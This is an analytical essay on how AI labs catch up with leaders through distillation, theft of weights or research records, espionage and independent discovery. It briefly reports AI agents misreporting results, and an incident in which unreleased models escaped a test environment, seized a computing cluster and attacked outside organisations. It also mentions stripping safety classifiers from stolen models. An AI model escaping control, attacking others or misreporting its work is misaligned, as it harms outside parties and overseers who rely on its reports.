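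Lambert and Epoch AI partly agree. Like Lambert, Epoch AI thinks that followers need their own reinforcement learning, and Lambert accepts that distillation can produce large gains for a lab that has little of its own to build on. Much of their remaining disagreement is over whether a head start at the beginning of post-training still improves the finished model. A lab could test this by training the same base model with and without the teacher's answers, giving both versions the same reinforcement learning, and comparing the results. The comparisons that Anthropic and OpenAI have published instead test the value of seeing full reasoning rather than summaries.

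The campaigns give some support to sceptics who doubt that Claude's answers kept Chinese labs close, because the companies that took more answers did not always make better models. Moonshot had about an eighth as many exchanges as Alibaba and a quarter as many as MiniMax, but Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, rank its Kimi K3.1 Pro above the other open-weight models they discuss. DeepSeek took so little that Interconnects expected the effect on its next model to be negligible. The comparison is rough because the counts cover different periods and leave out any exchanges Anthropic missed and any answers taken from OpenAI or Google.

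SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't be used to tell how much Chinese labs worked out for themselves and how much they copied. The new defences might make this clearer, if Anthropic and OpenAI really have cut off most of the supply of outputs. Models trained mainly on data from after October 2026 should start to appear in early 2027. Chinese open-weight models are now four to six months behind by Lambert's measure, and if that gap doesn't grow, distillation was not the main reason they kept up. The cause of a wider gap would be harder to identify, because Washington announced tighter limits on chips in November and a shortage of compute would have the same effect.

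Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants governments to establish how much distillation contributes to rivals' progress before they restrict models because of it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, would prioritize addressing distillation anyway, because they think its influence is plausibly significant and that it is easier to fix than most of the other ways Chinese labs draw on American work, such as smuggled chips and espionage.

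### When the best model stays inside

Because a follower cannot distil a model that it cannot query, its delay, counted from the day the leader's staff first use the model, is

hold-back period + time to collect answers + time to train.

The Alibaba campaign took about six weeks to collect its answers, and a new training run might take three months. The table combines these times with several hold-back periods.

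| Hold-back period | Collecting | Training | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks | 13 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 15 weeks, from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5 | 6 weeks | 13 weeks | 34 weeks |
| 26 weeks, about as long as for GPT-4 | 6 weeks | 13 weeks | 45 weeks |
| A year | 6 weeks | 13 weeks | 71 weeks |

A follower can shorten the delay by training while it is still collecting outputs, as MiniMax apparently did, or by fine-tuning a model it already has, which may take weeks rather than months. It cannot shorten the hold-back period, because the leader decides when to release its model. As followers collect and train faster, that period accounts for a larger share of the delay.

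On these figures, a new model trained on Fable 5's answers would have been ready around 20 October, 19 weeks after the release. Lambert also thinks the dates make it unlikely that Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, two of the strongest Chinese models of the summer, were trained on Fable 5's answers, though later models could be. The 19-week estimate is optimistic for a rival, because Fable 5 has classifiers that look for distillation.

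A leader could also keep its best model private and sell a weaker one trained on the best model's answers. Followers who trained on the weaker model's outputs would then gain some of the private model's ability. According to Interconnects, frontier labs already use internal-only models to generate training data, and the models they sell can be close in ability to those internal models. Epoch AI notes that people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time in head-to-head comparisons.

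DeepSeek's results give a rough idea of how much performance would remain after two rounds of distillation. Its 32-billion-parameter student kept 91% of R1's score on the AIME and 87% on GPQA. If a second student lost the same proportion again, it would score about 66% and 54%, compared with R1's 79.8% and 71.5%. It would be clearly worse than the hidden model but still much better than a base model without a teacher, at least at mathematics.

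A lab that wanted to protect its lead in AI research could leave research tasks out of the released model's training. The censorship experiment suggests that a student model need not pick up a trait if the examples never touch on it. General skills such as writing code, running long tasks and finding faults are harder to withhold because customers pay for them. These skills make up much of an automated researcher's work, and MiniMax and Alibaba were trying to obtain them.

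Lambert expects distillation to help most when a model enters a new field in which the leader is far ahead, because even a first set of good examples is hard to produce without a stronger model. Research could still become such a field. If a leader's agents had learned to run research projects and nobody else's had, records of a few thousand of their projects might save a follower months, though the leader would have good reason to keep them private.

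Distillation gives a follower some of the leader's skill but not the methods behind it, so the follower would also have to keep copying. Each time the leader's agents improved the training again, the follower would have to wait for another release. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation leaves developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

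## What a stolen model or stolen research records would give a rival

A thief could take a model on the first day the leader's staff use it, while a follower that relies on distillation has to wait until the model goes on sale. The thief could also take things that are never sold. The most useful to another lab would be the weights, training code, training data and experiment records. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, also lists product plans and customer data, though these would help a competitor sell models more than build them.

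| Stolen item | What the thief can do at once | What else it needs | How long the benefit lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, remove its restrictions and train it further | Chips, and engineers who can set it up | Until the thief could have had an equally good model anyway |
| Training code | Read the leader's methods and copy parts of them | Data, chips and replacements for the leader's internal systems | Until the leader or the thief finds better methods |
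| Training data | Add it to its own training runs | Chips and a working training method | Probably years for some of it |
| Experiment records | Skip the leader's failures and try what worked | Chips for retesting, and people or agents who can interpret the records | Weeks for some results, years for others |

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of code from its coding agent, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026). Competitors could find useful details there, including the tool's architecture, unreleased features and data on the performance of internal models, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Programmers had made more than 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic removed the code (*Inside Claude Code*). But the code only connects a finished model to files and tools and does not train models, so nobody could use it to build Claude.

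Training code would be worth more because it contains the methods. But a lab writes it for its own chips and internal systems, which a thief would have to replace, so copying one method may be easier than getting all the code to run.

Data is easier to move between labs. Patel and Han attributed a twelvefold gain in training efficiency over six years to better data, or about 1.5 times per year. This suggests that a lab with year-old data would need about 50% more compute than one with the newest data, or more if private data improves faster than the public datasets they tested.

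### Copying the researchers

The usual argument for guarding weights is that they are expensive to produce. *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) presents this argument in an interview with Nevo, who studies AI security at RAND. Training cost an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid that cost and could run the model for less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. The thief might still have to work out details of the architecture, but Nevo considered such problems minor.

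A stolen model is hard to sell as a product, though. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief with fewer chips could not match the owner's prices. The owner could also recognise its model if, for instance, it had trained the model to respond to a secret phrase. Neither problem matters much if the model is an automated researcher, because the thief can use it in private instead of selling it.

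A rival that stole an automated researcher's weights would have a copy of the lab's research workforce and could run as many researchers as its chips allowed. It would need to copy only a few terabytes of files, and the leading lab would keep all of its own researchers. Human researchers can't be copied. A rival can hire only those who agree to come, and their old employer loses them and soon notices.

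The thief would also get more than a paying customer does. It could run a model like Fable 5 without the classifiers that block help with building frontier models, and train away any remaining refusals. It could read all of the model's reasoning. It could see the probability the model gives every token, which would let it distil the model into a smaller, cheaper one more efficiently than it could from text alone.

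How much a stolen model speeds up research depends on what the thief was using before. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an unreleased GPT-8 that makes AI research five times as fast, and that a lagging country steals it to get the same speed-up. If that country's own agents already made research three times as fast, the stolen model would raise its pace by only two-thirds. Banerjee also doubts that stolen weights are worth much if open-weight models are just a couple of months behind. Lambert estimates that Chinese open-weight models are four to six months behind.

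These arguments rest on reasoning and scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Today's agents still need people to choose problems and catch false results, so a lab that stole a model now would get very capable assistants but would need good researchers of its own to direct them.

### How many agents a thief could run

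The copied AI researchers would need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. A thief with a tenth of the leader's compute, divided the same way between the two, could run a tenth as many agents and experiments.

It could also divide its compute differently. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its agent and 25% for experiments. A thief with a tenth of OpenBrain's compute could run the same number of copies, but they would take up 60% of its chips. Even if it spent the remaining 40% on experiments, it would have less than a sixth as much compute for them as OpenBrain. It would have as many AI researchers as OpenBrain, but most would be waiting for chips to run experiments, and no compute would be left to train a new model.

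A thief does have one advantage, since it doesn't have to serve customers. In the scenario, OpenBrain spends 31% of its compute on agents and experiments together. A thief with a tenth as many chips would have almost a third as much research compute as OpenBrain if it used them all for this work. It could not keep this up for long, because it would eventually have to train a model with what it had learned.

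The scenario estimates that DeepCent, with the stolen model and half of OpenBrain's compute, progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. This estimate is a judgement about a fictional company.

Running costs matter more if a model needs long chains of reasoning. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, calculates that if a model uses a hundred times as much compute per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A thief who used such a model heavily could spend far more on running it than the owner spent on training it.

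The copied agents would also lack the leader's tools, data and past results unless the thief took those too. They couldn't look up what earlier agents had tried or run new experiments with the leader's purpose-built software, and would have to start with unfamiliar software, perhaps on different chips. Banerjee expects the weights to reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the lab made it. The agents could help rebuild what was missing, but that would take time and compute the thief had hoped to spend on research.

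### How quickly the copy ages

Stolen weights do not wear out, and the leader cannot take them back, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. But they become less valuable as models improve. Ord estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about four each year. If a stolen model cost $100 million to train, then a year later the thief could train an equally capable one for about $25 million, and a year after that for about $6 million.

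A stolen model falls behind as fast as the leader improves. If the leader starts improving twice as fast, a six-month-old copy is as far behind as a year-old copy was before. Faster progress also makes the time a thief needs to set up the copy matter more. Suppose setup takes two months and the leader replaces its best model every six months. A thief who stole the model on its first day could use it for four months before the leader replaced it. If the leader replaced its models every three months, the thief would have only one month.

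Some estimates of the benefit are much larger. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", and Nevo also thought a thief might gain years. This is plausible for a country that is years behind. But a lab that would have matched the model on its own in nine months gains those nine months, plus whatever extra progress the copy helps it make in that time. If Amodei is right about how close the leading Chinese labs are, they would probably gain months rather than years.

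### When know-how turns into files

In a lab of human researchers, an intruder who copied every file would still miss a lot. Dean (2025) estimated in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, that around 1,000 employees of a leading American lab had broad access to its algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. Dean expected automation to help labs limit access to the latest secrets to about 200 people during 2027, and then to about 100.

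Agents have to write down more of what they learn than human researchers do, because an agent starts a task with only what is in its weights and what it can read. A lesson from one project reaches agents on another through files or further training. In *AI 2027*, human researchers often propose an idea and then receive a report that the AIs tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. A rival that stole thousands of these reports would know about failures it used to learn about by hiring the people involved.

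A year of complete research records could take up nearly as much space as a frontier model's weights, which Dean puts at 2 terabytes. If 1,000 agents each wrote a million tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, that would come to 4 gigabytes of text a day, or about 1.5 terabytes a year. The valuable part is much smaller. Dean measures security by how well a lab protects the most important 10 kilobytes of information from the past month, which is only a few pages. An automated lab would probably have its agents write summaries for one another, and a thief would want those most.

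Stolen records could also mislead the thief, because agents sometimes misreport their results. A lab might also plant false results to catch spies. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes deliberate misinformation among the defences for highly protected labs. Checking a stolen result means running the experiment again, whereas a thief can test a stolen model in an afternoon. Even with an accurate account, the thief's agents may be unable to make a method work, as Fable 5's failure in Owen and Bye's test suggests.

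The records also may not stay readable. *AI 2027* imagines later agents that store their memories as lists of numbers instead of text. A thief would probably need the model that wrote them, or one trained to understand them, to use them. Labs might also train their agents on internal documents so the agents don't have to look everything up. Banerjee notes that someone who stole the weights could then get some of the lab's secrets by asking the model.

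### Whether weights or methods are worth more

Stolen weights have the advantage that a rival can use them immediately. They combine the results of the leader's compute, data and methods, and the thief does not have to understand how the lab produced them. Nevo mainly worried that someone would use a stolen model to do something terrible, and the owner having a better model a few months later would not prevent that.

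Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some algorithmic insights are strategically more valuable than any single model. They call insights "the capacity to build frontier AI, not merely to use a particular instance". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model using people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the idea before publication would have gained no new model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. Insights can stay valuable for anywhere from a few weeks to years.

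A stolen insight is of little use to a thief who lacks the compute, data and engineers to apply it, though the thief could sell it to someone who has them. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal American algorithmic secrets but gain little from them because Russia has no major AI project. A country in that position could do more with stolen weights, if it had the chips to run them.

The difference between using a model and being able to build one is smaller when the model is an automated researcher, because its weights would help the thief find new methods and rediscover the leader's old ones. Rediscovery takes experiments, so having the research records as well could save the thief a great deal of compute.

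Suppose the leader's agents ran 10,000 experiments of equal size in a year and found 100 improvements. A thief with a tenth of the compute could run 1,000 a year. If it stole only the weights, the copied agents would need about ten years to repeat the search, though clues from papers and products would shorten it. If it stole the records, it could test each of the 100 improvements three times in about sixteen weeks. It would then have to train a model that used them, whereas a thief with the weights would already have such a model and could train it further.

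A rival with few chips therefore has more to gain from records than the workforce comparison suggests, as long as it can carry out the final training run. Kaplan's figures suggest that some labs with much less compute than Anthropic could do so. A rival with plenty of chips but weaker models would gain more from the weights, because it could run as many agents as the leader once it had set them up. The think tank IFP expects internal weights and research advances to become more valuable to rivals and intelligence services as labs automate.

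A thief may get both the model and the research records. Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already taken many of the algorithmic secrets. A thief with both could have the copied agents search the leader's records for experiments worth repeating.

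## Whether espionage would replace the lawful channels

A follower that can hire the leader's staff, read its papers and distil its models has less reason to steal from it. If those channels yield less while the leader's models and research records become more valuable, theft becomes more attractive. If followers substitute theft for the lawful channels, closing those channels might not protect a lead for long.

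### When theft pays

A lab that steals can go on hiring and distilling, so a theft is worth only what it adds to what the lab would have learned anyway. It pays if

*pG* > *C* + *qF*,

where *p* is the chance that the theft succeeds, *G* is the extra gain if it does, *C* is the cost of trying, *q* is the chance of punishment and *F* is what the punishment would cost.

Suppose an espionage attempt would cost $50 million for either of two followers, one backed by a foreign state and the other an American company. The state-backed follower has a 10% chance of a punishment that would cost it $200 million, so its expected cost is $70 million. The American company has a 30% chance of losing $2 billion in damages and lost business, so its expected cost is $650 million.

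| Millions of dollars | Now | Lawful channels weaken | The secrets also double in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the leader's secrets to a follower | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share the follower would learn lawfully | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Extra gain from a successful theft | 200 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Chance of success | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected gain | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| Expected cost, state-backed follower | 70 | 70 | 70 |
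| Expected cost, American company | 650 | 650 | 650 |

The state-backed follower has no reason to steal until the lawful channels weaken. It then has one even though the leader has improved its security and cut the chance of a successful theft from 30% to 20%. At 20%, theft becomes profitable when the follower can lawfully learn less than 65% of the secrets' value. If the secrets then double in value, the leader would have to push the chance of success below about 6% to make theft unprofitable again.

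Theft is a bad bet for the American company in every column. With a 20% chance of success, the extra gain would have to exceed $3.25 billion for theft to be worthwhile. Espionage could therefore replace the lawful channels between countries but not between two labs in San Francisco.

The example may overstate how close the state-backed follower's decision is. A country with a large intelligence service might already find theft worthwhile. If so, weaker lawful channels would affect only how much it steals.

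### Who has to fear the courts

An American lab that stole from another would risk damages, an order to stop using what it took, and criminal charges. It would also have to explain the theft to business customers who trust it with their own data. But an engineer may still take files in the hope of getting a better job or starting a company, and a rival could benefit without asking for them. As xAI found when it sued OpenAI, a court won't blame an engineer's new employer without evidence of what that employer itself did.

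Companies abroad have less to fear from the courts. Lawsuits and prosecutions are often inadequate when the thieves or those who benefit are overseas, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old criminal case against a group of Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. It had accused them of stealing the chemical company DuPont's method for making titanium dioxide.

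The US government can also sanction foreign companies under a 2022 law against trade-secret theft, and it first did so in February 2026. That case was about cyber tools, and the wider round of sanctions included targets in Russia and the United Arab Emirates (Reuters, 2026). The government used the law again in October, in a case about AI.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began taking files in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages about the chips and software Google's data centres use to train large models.

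In 2023 Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that, according to the State Department, he promoted the company's ability to reproduce Google's infrastructure in China. The Beijing investor MiraclePlus gave him seed money for a stake.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco took three hours to convict a former Google engineer on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for stealing trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

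In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. Chhabria found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He let the seven theft convictions stand.

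Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

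It is also unclear whether any follower gained from the files. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". Even if the lawyer was wrong, the verdict does not establish that anyone trained a better model with Google's secrets.

The case is weak evidence that espionage would replace the lawful channels. Ding started in 2022, before OpenAI stopped describing how it trained its flagship models, and he took data centre details that nobody could have learned by distilling a model. He seems to have wanted material for his own company, a motive he would have had even if every lab had kept publishing. His sentence matters more for the future, because an engineer tempted to do the same now knows that the punishment can be less than a year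 in prison.

### Theft, accusation and distillation

Other known breaches are smaller or less certain, and none publicly confirmed by December 2025 was a theft of model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 policy essay, lists several. In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began, through access the company had given a contractor. Being able to use a model is much less valuable to a rival than having its weights.

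Public debate often mixes theft with two other complaints against Chinese companies, which concern distillation and chip exports. In September, US security agencies accused six companies of distillation, which does not involve copying a lab's files. The Next Web notes that enforcement has been most active on chips, with Taiwanese prosecutors detaining an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation and the United States charging a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China. Ding's is the only conviction for stealing a frontier lab's secrets that the public record clearly supports, though other investigations may be under way.

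American officials treat espionage as a national security matter. When the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities in October, its spokesman called trade-secret theft "a serious threat". China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the country's AI achievements have "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", ABC News reports. Neither statement included evidence of how much stolen knowledge Chinese labs have used.

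A short list of known cases is poor evidence that theft is rare, since spies try to leave no trace. Historians know the extent of one earlier spying campaign mainly because a database survived by luck.

### What East Germany gained by spying

East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept a database of what its informants in the West sent home, including 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 1968 to 1989. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) matched these to sixteen industries and tested whether an industry that received more of them narrowed its gap with West Germany in total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

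In the version of their study published in 2020, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without its spying on West Germany, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. To check that the secrets caused the change, they repeated the estimate using only information from informants who were already active when the period began, and found slightly larger effects. The same secrets had no effect on West Germany's gap with other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany received them.

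The best historical evidence that espionage replaces lawful channels comes from East Germany, which relied more on spying as Western governments tightened restrictions on exports of advanced technology to the Eastern Bloc. East German companies sent the intelligence service lists of what they wanted, and the service even had a branch office at the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena. A state-backed AI lab could have a similar arrangement, and would then pay little of the cost of a theft.

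The timing fits less well. The flow of secrets fell during the 1970s and peaked at 15,658 items in 1988, but it began to rise in 1979, before the Reagan administration took office in 1981 and the West stepped up its controls. East Germany's leaders had also decided in the 1970s to make the country a world leader in computing, which made foreign chip designs more valuable to them. The spying may have grown for this reason, and not only because lawful trade shrank.

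Spying was also extremely profitable on average. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, cites a return of more than 500 to 1 on a programme that cost €11 million. A country that earned anything like this would have had good reason to spy even without an embargo. However, much of the material was useless, and relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gains. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer.

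The gains were largest in industries already close to West Germany's level. If AI is similar, theft would help a lab six months behind more than one three years behind, because the closer lab has the engineers and equipment to use what it steals.

East Germany spied a great deal and collected more information on electronics than on any other industry, but its electronics industry still fell behind West Germany's. In 1989 West Germany's was 416% more productive. The 2017 paper estimates that the figure would have been 562% without espionage.

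Part of the reason may be that stolen knowledge replaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more secrets tended to apply for fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the whole programme a failure because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that research needs. Glitz and Meyersson also find that the programme harmed research, but think it was still worthwhile. An AI lab that expected its government to deliver the leader's next method might likewise give its own researchers less compute, and would be in trouble if the deliveries stopped.

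Deliveries could also be slow. Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a new memory chip in November 1986, and several items that partly met the request arrived between May and September 1988. A method that took eighteen months to steal would be of little use to an AI lab if the leader had replaced it twice by then. Digital files can travel much faster, but the thief still has to get access and find the right ones.

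The Soviet atomic bomb is the more famous case. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb, passed its design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. The United States kept this research almost entirely secret, so the Soviet Union had few lawful ways to learn from it. A follower would be in a similar position if a leading lab kept its best model inside. But East Germany's sixteen industries allow a much better estimate of the effect of spying, because there was only one Soviet bomb project and no identical project without spies to compare it with.

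Theft has often gone along with hiring. Glitz and Meyersson quote a history of American industrial spies in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, who looked for both machines and the skilled workers needed to run and maintain them. If a lab's staff no longer understand its methods, hiring them will help a thief less in making sense of its files, and the thief's own AI agents would have to do that instead.

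### Five levels of security

How often theft succeeds depends partly on the target. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of security for model weights, based on which attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state hackers, in most of their routine operations |
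| 5 | The most capable state hackers, in most of the operations they care about most |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier labs at roughly level 3. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were between levels 2 and 3, and that some of the more advanced ones were starting on level 4 measures. These are outsiders' judgements, and labs do not publish enough for anyone to check them. If they are right, labs are better protected against criminals and disloyal employees, whom the law can punish, than against states, which it mostly can't.

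Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes two security measures that go beyond level 3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The company's computers run only approved programs, as level 4 requires. It also limits how fast data can leave its network, but it enforces that limit through the network itself, while level 4 would require hardware enforcement. In a published roadmap, the company also acknowledges that its present security falls short of what it wants within about a year.

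Level 5 is much further off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier labs falls short of it, and that reaching it while staying productive would take unprecedented coordination between labs, data-centre companies and governments. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for the data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They describe the attackers it is meant to guard against as having expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

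Securing a model's weights does not protect the ideas in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose a separate set of five security levels for algorithmic insights, so a lab might protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. The twenty experts they consulted thought that spies who work through people and staff who are careless or disloyal were a serious threat whatever the attacker's resources. The main remedy is to divide information so that few people know a whole method.

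Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company can reach level 3 for insights while working more or less like a normal company. Levels 4 and 5 would mean isolated buildings, government-style background checks, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to, probably with government help. A lab that accepts these measures might slow its research enough to lose some of the lead it is protecting. A lab whose agents do most of the research would lose less, because it would have fewer people to restrict.

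### What governments could do

A lab can harden its own systems, but it can't do the work of an intelligence service. In August 2026 IFP proposed that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA jointly track foreign spying on American AI companies and help the companies detect it. The agencies would help labs compartmentalise their information, watch for unusual activity and mislead spies. IFP also wants defence and intelligence agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility.

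Under IFP's plan, American intelligence agencies would also spy on Chinese regulators, lab executives, leading researchers and the labs' computer systems. The purpose is to warn the government of dangerous developments and evasion of chip controls, not to copy Chinese methods. But the proposal has partly the same cause as any switch by rivals from lawful channels to espionage, because a government that can't learn about a foreign lab's best model from a public release has more reason to spy on it.

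Stix and colleagues suggest that labs tell the government about their internal models in exchange for better security. This arrangement would make the most sense for an American lab worried about foreign states. It would be harder to set up for a company that operates in several countries, or one that fears its own government's interest in its technology.

### Fewer ways in, and more agents inside

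Keeping a model internal removes some ways of reaching it. No customers or partners have access that a thief could exploit, and the breach of Mythos Preview in April came through this kind of outside access. If the lab also employs fewer researchers, a foreign intelligence service has fewer people to recruit. Stix and colleagues recommend giving staff only the access to internal models that their work requires, perhaps with security clearances.

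The agents that replace those researchers create other risks. They need access to code, experiment records and training systems to do their work, and there may be thousands of them. Human employees differ in what would persuade them to betray their employer, but agents that run on the same weights are likely to share weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them.

An AI agent could also take a lab's secrets outside without a spy's help. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. IFP expects some agents to seek weights and research advances for their own ends. That would be a new kind of leak, but it would help a follower only if the follower obtained what the agent took.

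Labs don't always give internal models extra protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that these models may lack safeguards, or that researchers may have deliberately trained them to misbehave, and that outsiders hardly ever examine them. It recommends that labs list all such models and protect the riskier ones at least well enough to withstand the kind of attackers level 4 is meant to stop. OpenAI's policy requires more security for some internal models, but only once they reach, or OpenAI expects them to reach, its "Critical" level of danger.

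In the invented example, a lab that kept its model internal would have to cut a state-backed thief's chance of success from 20% to below 6% to offset the greater value of its secrets. Having no customers and a smaller staff might achieve part of that reduction, but with security around level 3, these seem unlikely to be enough against a determined state. The penalty would still deter an American competitor, regardless of the lab's security.

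### What would count as evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation in the autumn of 2026, which provides a natural test of the substitution argument. If it is right, some of the groups that lost access to Claude's and GPT's answers should turn to stealing in 2027. Attempts should increase most among groups that relied most on distillation and are hard for American courts to reach. These attempts should also target training data and research records more often than customer data, which would do little to help a follower build models.

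A general rise in break-ins would be much weaker evidence that espionage was replacing the lawful channels, because AI is making hacking easier. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. If attacks on banks and drug companies rose as fast as attacks on AI labs, easier hacking would be the more likely explanation. Break-ins could also appear to rise because a lab that looks harder for intruders will find more of them.

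The tracking that IFP proposes would let officials make these comparisons early, while the courts are far slower. Prosecutors say Ding began taking files in about May 2022. His indictment came in March 2024 and the verdict in January 2026. On that timetable, a theft that began in December 2026 would lead to charges in late 2028 and a verdict in 2030.

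## What followers learn from suppliers, open research and their own experiments

Even if a leading lab's staff never left and no outsider ever had access to its best model, its rivals could still make the same discoveries themselves, buy from the same suppliers, read what other developers publish, and do research with whatever older model the leader still sold.

### How often people discover the same thing

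Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes how often scientists working separately make the same discovery. Two other sociologists had listed about 150 cases by 1922. Merton argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings stayed unknown after his death until other people made the same discoveries.

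Merton also warned that lists of repeated discoveries leave out everyone who tried and failed, so they don't show how many capable people must work on a problem before somebody is likely to solve it. If too few people work on it, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable". In AI, only a few labs can afford frontier research, so the leader may have too few rivals to guarantee that one of them will repeat its discoveries.

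*How common is independent discovery?*, by Clancy, reviews later, more careful attempts to count independent discoveries. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests about 2.5% of projects end that way. Hill and Stein found that more than one team had worked out 2.9% of protein structures. If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance each year of publishing an idea that its first discoverer abandoned, the idea will probably still be unpublished twenty years later.

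However, researchers crowd around problems that look important. If the chance that someone finds an idea is 10% a year, the probability that nobody finds it in twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the biggest ideas usually have several potential discoverers, while the details often have only one. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) studied more than 40 million journal articles and similarly found that breakthroughs tended to have several independent discoverers.

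An AI lab's progress probably comes from both kinds of idea. For example, half the improvement in a leader's new model might come from ten big ideas that the whole field is looking for, and half from ninety small adjustments. A follower with a 60% chance of finding each big idea within a year and a 10% chance of finding each small one would, on average, find 15 of the 100 and gain 35% of the improvement.

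But the follower will also make small improvements the leader missed. Something similar happened in mathematics during the Cold War, according to research by Borjas and Doran that Clancy describes. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years. He then asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet it is far from clear that access to Soviet work greatly improved American mathematics overall. A lab can miss most of a rival's discoveries without falling behind if it makes enough of its own.

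### Two proofs about four hours apart

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the conjecture concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is like the determinant taught in schools but without the minus signs. Computers can work out determinants quickly even for large tables, but Valiant conjectured that no fast method based on addition and multiplication exists for the permanent.

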